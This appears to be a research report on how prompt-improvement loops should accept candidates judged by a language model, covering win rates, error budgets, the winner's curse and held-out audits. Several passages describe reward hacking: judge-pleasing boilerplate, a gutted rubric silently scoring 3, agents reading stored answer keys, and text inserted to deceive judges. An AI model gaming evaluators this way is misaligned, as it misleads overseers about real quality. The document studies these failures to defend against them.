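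The tests also covered typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. These cost about a thirty-seventh as much per verdict, which makes them attractive for a loop. In most of the tests, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that the model had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those above 90%. A candidate that differs from the incumbent by one instruction produces mainly close comparisons, so the shop's verdicts are likely to be easier to sway than verdicts on two unrelated models.

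Length preferences vary so much between judges that no single trick works on all of them. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for longer answers in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench, but warns against generalising from one rubric. *Judging the Judges* (2026) added filler to answers and found a strong preference for the longer version in Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40), almost none in GPT-4o (−0.04), and a slight preference for the shorter version in Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12). If the judge prefers shorter answers, a loop could instead keep shortening the replies until some omit the refund deadline.

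### Evidence from training, and from deliberate attacks

Some researchers use a judge's verdicts to train a model directly, which optimizes against the judge far more than a few dozen accept-or-reject decisions do. Their results are mixed. In a preliminary run in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a judge picked the better of two solutions instead of assessing one. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than the usual one, because the verdicts depended on things other than correctness. The researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool.

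Work on images and video found the opposite. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained an image generator on the scores of a fixed reward model, and the pictures drifted toward a dark style that scored well. Converting the same scores into win rates among the pictures in each batch greatly reduced the drift. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), on generated driving videos, also reports exploitation with separate scores and better results with comparisons, though only in five scenes. It attributes the exploitation to training, which magnifies negligible differences between scores into strong signals. An acceptance rule doesn't magnify differences, and rule (c) ignores negligible ones, so this evidence applies only weakly to the shop. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a production system for chat characters, trains on separate scores but evaluates new versions by win rates from both a scoring model and a comparing model, partly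 to limit exploitation.

However, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found that absolute scoring was significantly more vulnerable to text inserted to deceive the LLM judge than comparison was.

This doesn't contradict the flip experiment, because the two threats are different. Inserted text doesn't belong in the reply and is meant to get a high score whatever the reply says. A judge that sees only that reply has nothing to compare it with, while a pairwise judge also sees a normal reply. A confident tone runs through an otherwise normal reply, and a judge notices a difference in tone more easily when it sees two replies together. A team that writes its own prompts has more reason to worry about tone. If outsiders could submit candidates, inserted text would matter more, and pairwise comparison would be the safer format against it.

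### Reports from production loops

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives the most detailed account of exploitation in working loops. Wahi ran prompt-improvement loops for several months on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. The task loops used absolute scoring. They marked each case pass or fail on its own and kept a change if the pass rate did not fall, which is rule (b) with ties going to the candidate. Wahi ran no head-to-head comparisons, so the paper shows that absolute scoring can be exploited, but not whether it is easier to exploit than a win rate.

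In one compliance task, an agent had to flag faulty clauses and explain the faults, and a judge decided whether each explanation matched a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, so the loop changed the prompt to make every explanation open with a set passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at identifying faulty clauses than before.

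In terms of the model, this was a fixed trick that could produce a gain only once. It still made later measurements less useful, because a better prompt without the set passage would have looked much worse. Results on the clauses were also scored against human reviewers' decisions, independently of the judge's opinion of the explanation, so a gain in the judged measure alone was suspicious.

Another loop was built to improve a judge's prompt. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and the loop kept whichever prompt brought the judge's ratings closest to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the scoring program silently recorded a 3 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the typical reference rating than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop adopted the prompt.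 A person discovered the problem later. A confidence bound would probably have rejected so small a gain, but it would have approved the same prompt if the gain had been larger.

In a third loop, a data error had reversed a label. The agent correctly flagged missing tax clauses, but this was labeled a mistake, so the loop removed the tax rules from the prompt.

Wahi first tried to improve the judge. Four rounds of stricter definitions, score caps and verification steps did not raise its exact agreement with the reference ratings above the original 46.3%. Having the judge write its reasoning before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. A model had produced most of the reference ratings, so these figures only partly measure agreement with people.

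The system Wahi now uses gives the judge less authority. A second language model reviews each proposed change, but four mechanical checks come first, and the reviewer can't overrule them:

- The change may add at most one example.
- It may edit at most two instructions, or five when the loop has identified a need for restructuring.
- It may not tell the agent to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services.
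- The changed prompt must still be readable by the program and must keep the same output format.

Wahi also plants a case that no honest analysis can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. Agents prompted the idea by finding stored answer keys and scoring 100% on 47 contract cases. They scored 68.1% without access to files.

In about fifty rounds, the system recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six were changes that lowered the pass rate after the reviewer had approved them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three broke the rule on files and commands, and two added too many examples, apparently because the proposer's instructions allowed three and the check allowed one. The other two were the gutted prompt and an impossible case that an agent had passed. The count isn't an exact measure of what the checks caught, because it includes the gutted prompt, which Wahi says the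 loop had promoted.

In these field reports, most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, each pass rate came from a single run, all the models belonged to one family, and there was no control loop. Wahi's later paper therefore treats the rise to 80.0% as evidence that exploitation occurs, not as an estimate of its usual size.

The four checks might not have stopped that rise. Adding a set passage can be a single edit, and it breaks no format. New test cases wouldn't have exposed it either. Wahi points out that fresh cases scored by the same judge can miss a shortcut that works on that judge everywhere. The shop needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on the judge, such as a script that checks whether each refund reply gives the correct deadline.

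A mechanical limit can also stop an exploit from growing indefinitely, provided that it applies to the total change and not to each round. If each candidate's replies may be up to 5% longer than the incumbent's, replies can grow to 2.65 times their original length in twenty rounds. If replies may be at most 20% longer than the original prompt's, the loop can gain nothing more from length once it reaches that limit. A script can measure length exactly, but confidence is harder to measure, so the loop may still gain from a more confident tone after it reaches the length limit.

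## What happens when the rule is applied round after round?

At 95% confidence, rule (d) accepts an equally good candidate up to 5% of the time. If the shop's loop tests 100 such candidates over a weekend, it will wrongly accept about five on average, and the chance that it accepts none is less than 1%. A loop that keeps any candidate with more than 100 wins in 200 would accept about 47 of the 100.

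In a real run, some candidates are better than the incumbent, so the share of acceptances that are false matters more than the number of false acceptances. Suppose 10 of the 100 candidates have a true win rate of 60% and the other 90 are equal to the incumbent. With 200 messages per test, the loop accepts about nine of the 10 better candidates and four or five of the 90 equal ones, so about a third of its acceptances are false. If the better candidates have a true win rate of only 55%, the loop accepts about four of them, and more than half of its acceptances are false.

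Accepting an equal candidate does no direct harm, so the bound is most useful for rejecting worse ones. A candidate with a true win rate of 45% passes rule (d) in about one of every thousand tests, but it wins more than half of 200 comparisons about 7% of the time.

### An error budget for the whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of even one false acceptance in an entire run. They do this by making each test stricter than the last. In one version, the *k*-th candidate gets an error rate of

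0.05 / (*k*(*k* + 1))

These rates never add up to more than 5%, however long the loop runs, because 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1). The table shows what this would mean for the shop under the exact binomial test on 200 messages.

| Candidate | Error rate | Wins needed in 200 | Chance of accepting a true win rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without a budget | 5% | 113 | 86% |
| 1st | 2.5% | 115 | 79% |
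| 10th | 0.045% | 124 | 31% |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 132 | 5% |

By the hundredth candidate, the loop would reject nearly every real improvement of this size. Wu and colleagues found the same drawback when they simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in each of four settings. A plain 5% test made at least one false acceptance in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, and the budget lowered this to 0.2% or less. But the runs with a budget ended with lower quality in all four settings and used more evaluations. Nearly all the errors the budget prevented were acceptances of candidates with no effect, so preventing them helped little.

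Using a test made a bigger difference in another of their simulations, where the loop tuned a numerical method. Without a test, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one harmful change, compared with none under either test. But final performance rose only from 75.8% to 77.7%, and the tests used more than eight times as many evaluations.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) limits errors over a moving window of rounds so that the budget doesn't run out. When an old test leaves the window, the loop can reuse that test's share of the budget. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds a fixed budget into a system of coding agents. With the system's added mechanisms, two strong models solved four and five more of 52 software tasks. Those mechanisms include extra search and self-repair,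 so the result doesn't show what the budget contributed.

An error budget also doesn't prevent a slow decline if the rule tolerates small losses. Medical statisticians call this "bio-creep". In one simulation by Feng, Emerson and Simon, each new version of a diagnostic program was 2.5 points worse on one measure of accuracy and 1.25 points better on another, alternating which measure got worse. A policy that compared each version only with the last approved one let both measures fall. Policies that compared it with every approved version prevented this. But when the proposed versions improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and better, comparing with the last approved version gave the best average performance because it missed fewer improvements, while comparing only with the original version did worst.

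### The winner's curse

Many loops generate several candidates per round and test the one that looks best. This choice favours candidates that were lucky on the test items, so the winner's measured advantage is usually too large, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Litao Hu and Yutong Tang derive its size for fresh items:

average overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × σ × κ

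Here σ is the spread of the measured results among one round's candidates, and *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. κ is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal values, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Because all the candidates face the same incumbent, they share some errors, which don't affect which one wins. In Hu and Tang's experiments, about half of the error variance was shared.

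Suppose the shop writes four new prompts, all as good as the incumbent. On 200 messages, each win rate has a standard error of 3.5 points. Half of that variance is shared by all four, and the rest gives a standard error of about 2.5 points. The best of the four will show a win rate of 52.6% on average and will pass rule (d) about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a single prompt. The best of sixteen will pass about 31% of the time.

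The shop can allow for this by dividing the 5% error rate by the number of candidates. With four candidates, the winner would need 117 wins instead of 113. The shop could also use half of the messages to choose the winner and the other half to test it, but the test would then have only 100 messages.

Testing one candidate at a time doesn't remove the curse, because accepting only those that pass is a form of selection. A candidate with a true win rate of 53% passes rule (d) about 22% of the time, and when it does, its measured win rate averages 58%. If the shop accepts ten such candidates in a row and adds up the log-odds of their measured win rates, it will conclude that the current prompt would beat the original 96% of the time, when the true figure would be about 77%.

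### Reused items and lucky incumbents

The shop has only 200 messages, so it reuses them every round. An accepted prompt has usually been somewhat lucky on those messages, and this luck carries over into the next comparison. Suppose the incumbent's true mean score is 7.1 but it scored 7.3 on these messages. A candidate with a true mean of 7.2 will probably score about 7.2 and lose to a prompt it should have beaten.

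Whether a new comparison removes the luck depends on its source:

- If the judge happened to score some replies generously, judging them again removes it. Rule (d) does this automatically, because each candidate requires new verdicts. Rules (b) and (c) don't if the shop keeps the incumbent's old scores.
- If the model happened to write unusually good replies, the shop has to generate them again. Rule (d) doesn't help here if the incumbent's replies stay on file.
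- If the prompt happens to suit these 200 messages, only new messages remove the luck.

Rule (a) ignores the incumbent, so a lucky incumbent can't block later candidates. But reusing the same messages still favours candidates that suit those messages. *SkillSpec* (2026) handles the first two sources of luck by running each finalist several times on the same validation items and requiring that it not lose overall in any run. This doesn't remove the luck from the items themselves.

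Research on evolutionary algorithms, which improve a solution by random changes, gives a reason to doubt that the shop should test the incumbent again each time. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) notes that re-evaluation could smooth out noise but takes more computation, and that its usefulness was unclear. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, prove that re-evaluation can do serious harm.

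The algorithm tries to turn a string of *n* zeros and ones into all ones, and a string's score is the number of ones before the first zero. Noise sometimes flips one digit before scoring, so a string that begins with 80 ones can score 10 if the eleventh digit is flipped. If the algorithm re-evaluates the incumbent every round, one such low score lets a much worse candidate replace it. If the algorithm keeps the stored score, an incumbent whose stored score is too high only blocks progress until a candidate truly reaches that score.

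With stored scores and noise in half of all evaluations, the algorithm needs at most about 6*n*² rounds on average, compared with a bound of *n*² without noise, where *n* is the length of the string. With re-evaluation, the time grows faster than any power of *n* once the share of noisy evaluations exceeds the order of log(*n*)/*n*², which is around one in 2,000 for a string of 100 digits.

In the shop's loop, by contrast, one unlucky reply can't erase the incumbent's score on 200 messages, and a confidence bound adds further protection. But the same asymmetry remains. Most candidates in a mature loop are worse than the incumbent, so each new evaluation is another chance for a bad candidate to be accepted by luck.

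Hu and Tang saw signs of this in a small test. On a task with 64 items, loops that drew new items every round accepted 33 changes over three runs, while loops that reused the same items accepted 16. On held-out items, 39% of the changes accepted with new items were harmful, compared with 25% with reuse, and the final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3. The difference in harmful shares could be due to chance, and the loops with new items also had fewer valid candidates to choose from.

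In the larger experiment with 16 items, acceptances against a previously selected incumbent overstated the gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 implied by the model for fresh items. We would expect a lower figure if a lucky incumbent acts as an extra threshold. It is unclear whether that threshold blocks many real improvements. Of the late candidates, 14% seemed better than the incumbent by up to 1.8 points, but that difference is within the held-out score's margin of error.

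### Three studies of whole runs

ZayxShawn tested the betting rule on a problem with a known solution. The starting prompt included a planted instruction that made its answers worse, so removing it was one large improvement among many useless edits. The loop tested every edit on the same 40 arithmetic questions, and ZayxShawn used 120 separate questions to check whether accepted edits had really helped.

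Greedy acceptance made 3 to 3.4 changes per run, and 42% of them were false for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The betting test accepted only the one real improvement in each of the five runs, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations for the smaller model. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of questions avoided false acceptances just as well, so the benefit came from using a test rather than from betting in particular.

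Accuracy improved less clearly. With the smaller model, all three rules gained 57 points. With the larger model, the betting test gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the greedy runs varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. When ZayxShawn planted a milder flaw worth about 18 points, greedy acceptance gained all 18 and the betting test gained 14.

*SAGE* tested a stricter acceptance rule on agents that follow a written skill document, a page of procedures for a type of task. It started from *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which keeps any edit that raises the score on a reused set of tasks. *SAGE* kept *SkillOpt*'s method of proposing edits and changed only the acceptance rule. Besides its exact paired test and extra weight on losses, the new rule caps the share of already solved tasks that an edit may break.

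Across four models and five benchmarks, this gate broke fewer solved tasks than the original rule in 19 of 20 settings and tied in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about documents, accepted edits broke 42.8% of solved tasks under the original rule and none under this gate. The final scores are better evidence, because a gate that rejected every edit would also avoid breaking tasks. They were higher than with the original rule in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average.

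*SAGE* achieved 6.2 points of that gain with the task-by-task comparison alone and the other 2.5 after adding the significance test. But comparing the same tasks can't by itself change a decision, since a candidate has more wins than losses exactly when its mean is higher. The 6.2 points must therefore come mainly from the extra weight on losses and the cap on broken tasks. Each setting has one final score with no margin of error, so 20 wins out of 20 are more convincing than the size of any single gain.

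Hu and Tang ran the most careful of the three studies and fixed their hypotheses in advance. Small Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four candidates per round. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and school arithmetic (GSM8K). The loops selected candidates using 16, 64 or 256 reused items, and Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 held-out items.

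With 16 selection items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The table shows the true gains in percentage points, averaged over eight runs. The paired test is an exact test at the 5% level.

| Model and task | Greedy, 16 items | Paired test, 16 items | Greedy, 64 items | Paired test, 64 items | Greedy, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
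| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 18.5 | 14.6 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 19.8 | 13.6 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | −1.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

With 16 items, the paired test accepted only three changes in 32 runs, none of them harmful. Greedy acceptance made 69 changes, 19 of which lowered held-out accuracy, but it still ended well ahead of the paired test on TREC. Two less strict alternatives also trailed greedy acceptance on average. Choosing a candidate on half of the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points behind, and using a threshold calibrated on earlier runs ended 2.1 points behind. Neither difference was statistically significant.

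A newer model and established optimizers also overstated their progress. When Qwen3.5-4B started from a competent prompt and used 16 items, its loops reported gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the true changes were −1.5 and +0.2. GEPA, a program that improves prompts by analysing failures, reported a gain of 38.8 points on TREC with 16 validation items, but the true gain was 19.2. A larger validation set made GEPA's reports more accurate but didn't lead to better prompts, because the same number of evaluations covered far fewer candidates.

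### Why the results differ

The studies agree more about false acceptances than about their consequences. In ZayxShawn's controlled test, 10% to 33% of greedy acceptances lowered accuracy, and in Hu and Tang's runs with 16 items, 28% did. A stricter rule prevented most of these errors in both studies, but it improved the final result only when it didn't also reject valuable changes.

A strict rule was unlikely to miss the improvement in ZayxShawn's main test, because it was more than 50 points. In the study's other setting, no improvement was available, so rejecting everything was the best policy. Real loops usually have gains between these extremes. On TREC, the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often improved accuracy by 5 to 10 points, which a test on 16 items can't reliably detect. A strict rule then keeps the poor starting prompt, while a greedy one takes the improvement but also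 accepts a few bad edits later.

The number of items matters for the same reason. Hu and Tang also tested single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the paired test raised it by 0.06 and the betting test by 0.02. With 128 items, all three rules raised it by between 0.43 and 0.50 points. So the stricter rules helped with isolated decisions on small samples. This advantage may have disappeared over whole runs because the incumbent's lucky score already made greedy acceptance more cautious, without extra evaluations.

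*SAGE* is harder to reconcile with these results, since its rule was stricter and still led to better final scores. The stricter rule probably helped because bad edits could do a lot of damage. On some benchmarks, the edits that the original rule accepted broke around 40% of the tasks the agent could already solve, and the improvement was largest where the original rule did the most damage. *SAGE* also tuned its thresholds on held-out data, while Hu and Tang's paired test used a standard 5% level.

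The original rule can still help on such tasks. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.5's average accuracy on separate test questions by 23.5 points over having no skill document. The finished documents contained only one to four accepted edits, which left few chances for errors to accumulate.

How strict the shop's rule should be depends on how good its prompt already is. If the prompt is a rough first draft, the shop loses a lot by missing an improvement, so a lenient rule makes sense, preferably with as many messages as the shop can afford to test. If the prompt is the result of months of work, most rewrites will make it worse, and the shop loses little by using a strict rule.

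### What the guarantees cover

The 5% limits in ZayxShawn and *SAGE* apply to one candidate, chosen before the test and compared with the incumbent on items not used to choose either. A loop that picks the best of four candidates violates the first condition, and a loop that reuses its items violates the second. Both papers acknowledge that their limits don't cover a whole run. In such loops 5% is no longer a proven limit, though the rules may still work well in practice, as the papers' experiments suggest.

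Wu and colleagues' budget covers a whole run, even when earlier results determine which candidates come next, but every test still needs valid new evidence. Screening candidates on old items first, then confirming only the promising ones on new items, can reduce how many new items are needed. If the shop tests 40 candidates and four pass the screening, it needs 800 new messages instead of 8,000.

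They demonstrated this with an image classifier. In the first round, the chosen candidate was 11.7 points more accurate than the incumbent on the screening images and 11.9 points more accurate on the confirmation images, so the loop accepted it. In the second round, the best candidate was ahead by 0.43 points in screening, but the lead disappeared in confirmation and the loop rejected it. Both rounds drew images at random from the same pool of about 50,000, so the results support claims about accuracy on that pool but not on other images. Similarly, drawing at random from the shop's 200 messages would show only which prompt is better on those 200.

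Under these conditions, Wu and colleagues also prove that, with 95% probability, the incumbent never gets worse during the run. The proof requires a single fixed measure of quality. A mean score is one, but a win rate against a changing incumbent isn't, because even when every win is genuine, B can beat A, C can beat B, and A can beat C.

### From known answers to a judge's opinion

All three studies score answers against known solutions, so none tests a language model as judge. The effects of chance should carry over, because the calculations require only noisy measurements and a rule that keeps the highest. They may even be larger with a judge, because a judge can change its verdict when asked again, while Hu and Tang's scoring always gives the same answer the same mark. In their model, this extra noise makes the winner's curse worse if it differs from candidate to candidate.

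The size of the improvements that a strict test misses may be different for customer replies than for questions with right answers. On questions with right answers, a better prompt changes the result on only some of the items, and the rest are ties. A judge can prefer one of two customer replies even when both are acceptable, so a prompt that makes every reply slightly clearer could win on many messages. A strict test would then detect that improvement more easily than a small gain in accuracy. It would also more easily accept a prompt whose only advantage is a tone that the judge likes.

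*SAGE*'s cap on broken tasks would need adjusting too. The shop could count a reply as broken if its score falls from above 7.5 to below it under a new prompt. But a reply that scored 7.6 could score 7.4 the next time even if nothing changed, so the shop should count only larger drops, or judge the reply again before counting it.

The biggest difference is that held-out accuracy in these studies directly measures what the developers want. If the shop has the same judge assess 600 new messages, it learns how much of the measured progress was luck on the old ones. But a prompt that exploits the judge's biases will win on the new messages too, so the gap between results on old and new messages could be close to zero while the replies get worse.

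An error budget can't correct this either, because it only limits how often the rule accepts candidates that the judge doesn't truly prefer, and the judge does prefer this one. A lucky incumbent makes the next acceptance harder, but a biased judge can reward the same kind of change in every round.

### Checking progress on held-out items

Hu and Tang recommend checking a loop's reported gain on items that the developer sets aside before the run and the loop never uses for selection. At the end, the developer scores only the starting prompt and the current prompt on those items and reports the difference.

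In a test on 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops' reports after 19 rounds were 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical error (the root mean square) of 15.5 points. An audit on 64 held-out items removed the average bias and lowered the typical error to 5.7 points. It took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop used. Correcting the loop's records with a statistical formula, without any new items, removed most of the bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points.

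An error of 5.7 points is still large, since the average true gain in those runs was 6.2. Doubling the audit to 128 items lowered it only to 4.4, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take several hundred items. For loops that already selected on 256 items, the 64-item audit had a typical error of 6.7 points, compared with 4.7 for the loop's own report. The shop, with 200 messages, is closer to that case. It would also have to take the audit messages out of its selection set or collect new ones.

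The audit is more useful to the shop if people judge the replies. For each of 64 new messages, they could read the original and current prompts' replies in random order and pick the better one. Under the exact test, 40 wins would be enough to show that the current prompt is better. The shop should use the result only to measure progress, because if it chooses prompts by their audit results, the audit items become selection items too.

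Having the judge assess the same 64 pairs would also help explain a disappointing result. Suppose the loop has accepted ten prompts, each with a measured win rate of 58%, but people prefer the current prompt's reply on only 33 of the 64 messages. If the judge prefers it on 50, the loop has probably been selecting for the judge's taste rather than people's. If the judge also prefers it on only about 33, then probably either most of the reported progress was luck on the messages used in earlier rounds, or each prompt beat the one before it without the prompts improving overall.

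## Which rule chooses better in practice, and can the two be combined?

No one appears to have published a direct test of the two rules. Such a test would run the same improvement loop twice with the same judge, once accepting candidates by score differences and once by win rate, and have people compare the final prompts. Several studies compare the two kinds of judgement on fixed sets of outputs instead, and two of them give both methods the same number of judge calls.

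### Scores and comparisons at equal cost

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, had 12 language models judge the answers of 18 systems and checked the resulting rankings against human votes on Chatbot Arena. With 18 systems, comparing every pair in both orders takes 17 times as many calls as scoring every answer once, so they also tried comparing each system with just one reference system, an early GPT-4. The table gives the rank correlation with the human ranking for four of the judges.

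| Judge | Questions | Mean score | All pairs | One reference system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AlpacaEval | 0.854 | 0.884 | 0.880 |
| GPT-4o | Arena-Hard | 0.963 | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval | 0.849 | 0.911 | 0.907 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.928 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | AlpacaEval | 0.560 | 0.901 | 0.860 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Arena-Hard | 0.686 | 0.934 | 0.899 |
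| Mixtral 8x7B | AlpacaEval | 0.205 | 0.525 | 0.453 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Arena-Hard | 0.674 | 0.744 | 0.737 |

When Gao and colleagues cut the number of comparisons to match the number of scores, scoring was slightly better with strong judges and comparison was much better with weaker ones. Today's leading models are far stronger than any judge in the table, so the result for strong judges is probably the better guide for the shop. With a fixed budget, using more questions and fewer comparisons per question also helped.

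The weaker judges did badly with mean scores because they gave almost every answer the same score. For Llama on AlpacaEval, converting the scores on each question into wins and losses raised the correlation from 0.560 to 0.884 with no extra calls. But for Mixtral on Arena-Hard, the same conversion lowered the correlation from 0.674 to 0.269, so it doesn't reliably help.

Asking for a verdict on a five-point scale, from "much worse" to "much better", usually produced worse rankings than asking for a plain winner. With GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, the correlation fell from 0.884 to 0.662. In theory a graded verdict carries more information, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated that it would require fewer items. A team that wants to use fewer items this way should first check that its judge uses the grades consistently.

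The second equal-cost study is about a fixed bar. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o mini assess 232 machine learning conference submissions from their titles and abstracts alone. The model either rated each paper from 1 to 10 or compared pairs of papers, and Huang and Zhou converted the comparisons into Elo ratings on the same scale. The two methods ordered the papers about equally well, with rank correlations with the human reviewers' scores of 0.422 for direct ratings and 0.410 for comparisons.

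Absolute scores and pairwise comparisons gave very different results once Huang and Zhou set a bar at 6. Of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, the absolute scores put only 4.3% below the bar, while the comparisons put 66.4% there. GPT-4o mini had given 97% of the papers an absolute score between 6 and 8, so almost all of them passed. The Elo ratings from the comparisons seemed to separate papers better partly because the researchers had stretched them to fill the whole scale from 1 to 10.

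To compare how well the methods ranked papers, regardless of how high they scored them, Huang and Zhou adjusted each method's acceptance threshold until it rejected the same share of the 11,513 scored submissions as the reviewers did. The ratings' agreement with the reviewers rose from 0.004 to 0.112, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the comparisons reached 0.079. The ratings used 3 calls per paper and the comparisons used 12.5. Both methods are very poor at this task, and neither was right more often than a rule that rejects every paper.

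On the smaller set, the researchers gave each method five calls per paper. Averaging five ratings raised the rank correlation to 0.482, against 0.410 for comparisons. With matched rejection rates, agreement was 0.296 for ratings and 0.225 for comparisons. This difference in agreement is weak evidence for ratings, because their agreement varied between 0.251 and 0.349 with no clear trend as the number of ratings rose from one to five. Huang and Zhou concede that a Bradley-Terry fit would have used the comparisons better than Elo updates, which depend on the order in which results arrive. With two other models as judge, different methods performed best.

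At the original bar of 6, averaging more ratings didn't help, because it reduces noise but doesn't correct a misplaced bar. Huang and Zhou needed the true rejection rate to move the bar, and a shop doesn't know that rate. An improvement loop doesn't need it, because rule (c) subtracts the incumbent's score from the candidate's, which cancels the judge's generosity. Rule (c) therefore offers much of the advantage that pairwise judging appears to have over a fixed bar.

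### What a mean misses and what a win count misses

Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, compared mean scores with win counts without using a judge. They knew the correct answers, so they measured how close each model's output came to them. A model won an example if its output was closer than its rival's. The mean and the win count used the same measurements, so any disagreement between them came from the arithmetic.

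In one experiment, researchers copied six sets of generated texts, added long random strings to 5% of the texts in the copies, and ranked all twelve sets. The damaged copy of Llama 2's texts ranked ninth by mean edit distance, the average number of character changes needed to reach the correct text. It ranked fifth in a Bradley-Terry fit to the wins, because a ruined text counts as only one loss on an example, however bad it is.

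Levtsov and Ustalov conclude that mean scores can undervalue strong models that make rare but serious errors. But if those errors were wrong promises of a refund, the shop would want them to count heavily against a model.

A win count can also reward tiny advantages. Nine programs estimated the probability that a comment was toxic, and one of them, XGBoost, answered only 0 or 1. It was the least accurate of the nine, at 75.4%, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranked it first. Whenever XGBoost was right, its error was zero, so it beat programs that had answered 0.97. These narrow wins outnumbered its larger losses.

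### Which studies tested near-equal versions?

Huang and Zhou's 232 papers ranged from 1 to 10 in quality, and the systems in the table above ranged from weak to leading models. A candidate and its incumbent are much closer in quality. When Gao and colleagues looked only at systems with similar human ratings, nearly every combination of judge and method did much worse. With GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, agreement with the human ranking fell by about 25 points for systems within roughly 40 rating points of each other. On the Elo scale, a 40-point gap means the better system wins about 56% of the time, which is typical of the candidates in the shop's loop. Both scoring and comparison declined, so the shop can't tell from the overall results which would pick the better of two similar prompts.

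Levtsov and Ustalov simulated three models answering 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random. The accuracy scores showed no difference, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranked one model above the others. They attribute this to uneven numbers of comparisons. Any ranking without margins of error can produce such a false winner. A rule that used a confidence bound would usually have kept the incumbent.

*REHEARSE* (Ji and Ding, 2026) comes closest to testing an acceptance decision. It studies agents that edit machine learning code, run a training job and keep the edit if the result improves. Ji and Ding collected 296 pairs of proposed edits from public logs of such agents. Both edits in a pair were to the same version of a program, but only one had helped. Three language models read the descriptions of both edits and predicted which would work better. A prediction counted only if it stayed the same when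 the edits were shown in the opposite order. The models gave a consistent answer on most pairs, and 79.5% of those answers were right.

The predictions became less accurate as a program improved. On a larger set that included 70 pairs in which both edits had helped, accuracy was 82.8% before the agent had accepted any edit and 56.9% after it had accepted three or more. The models also gave consistent predictions more often, on 85% of the later pairs, so they were right on about 48% of those pairs and wrong on about 37%.

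Showing the models a short list of similar past edits, each marked as having worked or not, raised their accuracy on late edits to 83.5%. They answered 77% of these pairs, so they got about 64% of all late pairs right and 13% wrong. Late edits also brought much smaller gains, 0.3% on average compared with 3.6% at the start, so some of the decline in accuracy may have come from harder choices. But the improvement from showing past results suggests that missing information was a large part of it.

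Ji and Ding didn't test absolute scores, and their judges predicted results from descriptions instead of reading outputs. The remedy would also be harder to apply in the shop. In their setting, "worked" meant an improvement measured by a training job. Giving the shop's judge a list of prompts it had favored before could reinforce its existing preferences. The list would be safer if people had checked the outcomes.

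### How working optimisers decide

Four published optimisers use a judge's comparisons to guide the whole optimisation loop, but none requires a lower confidence bound on the win rate before accepting a candidate.

| Optimiser | What the judge compares | How it repeats the verdict | Use of confidence bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization | Candidate and current best, on three questions | Four rounds in random order | None |
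| Feedback Descent (drawings) | Candidate and current best, one drawing each | Both orders must agree, up to three tries | None |
| PrefPO | Two prompts from a pool | One verdict | None |
| Duel-Evolve | Many pairs of answers from a pool | Both orders must agree | Only to drop weak candidates |

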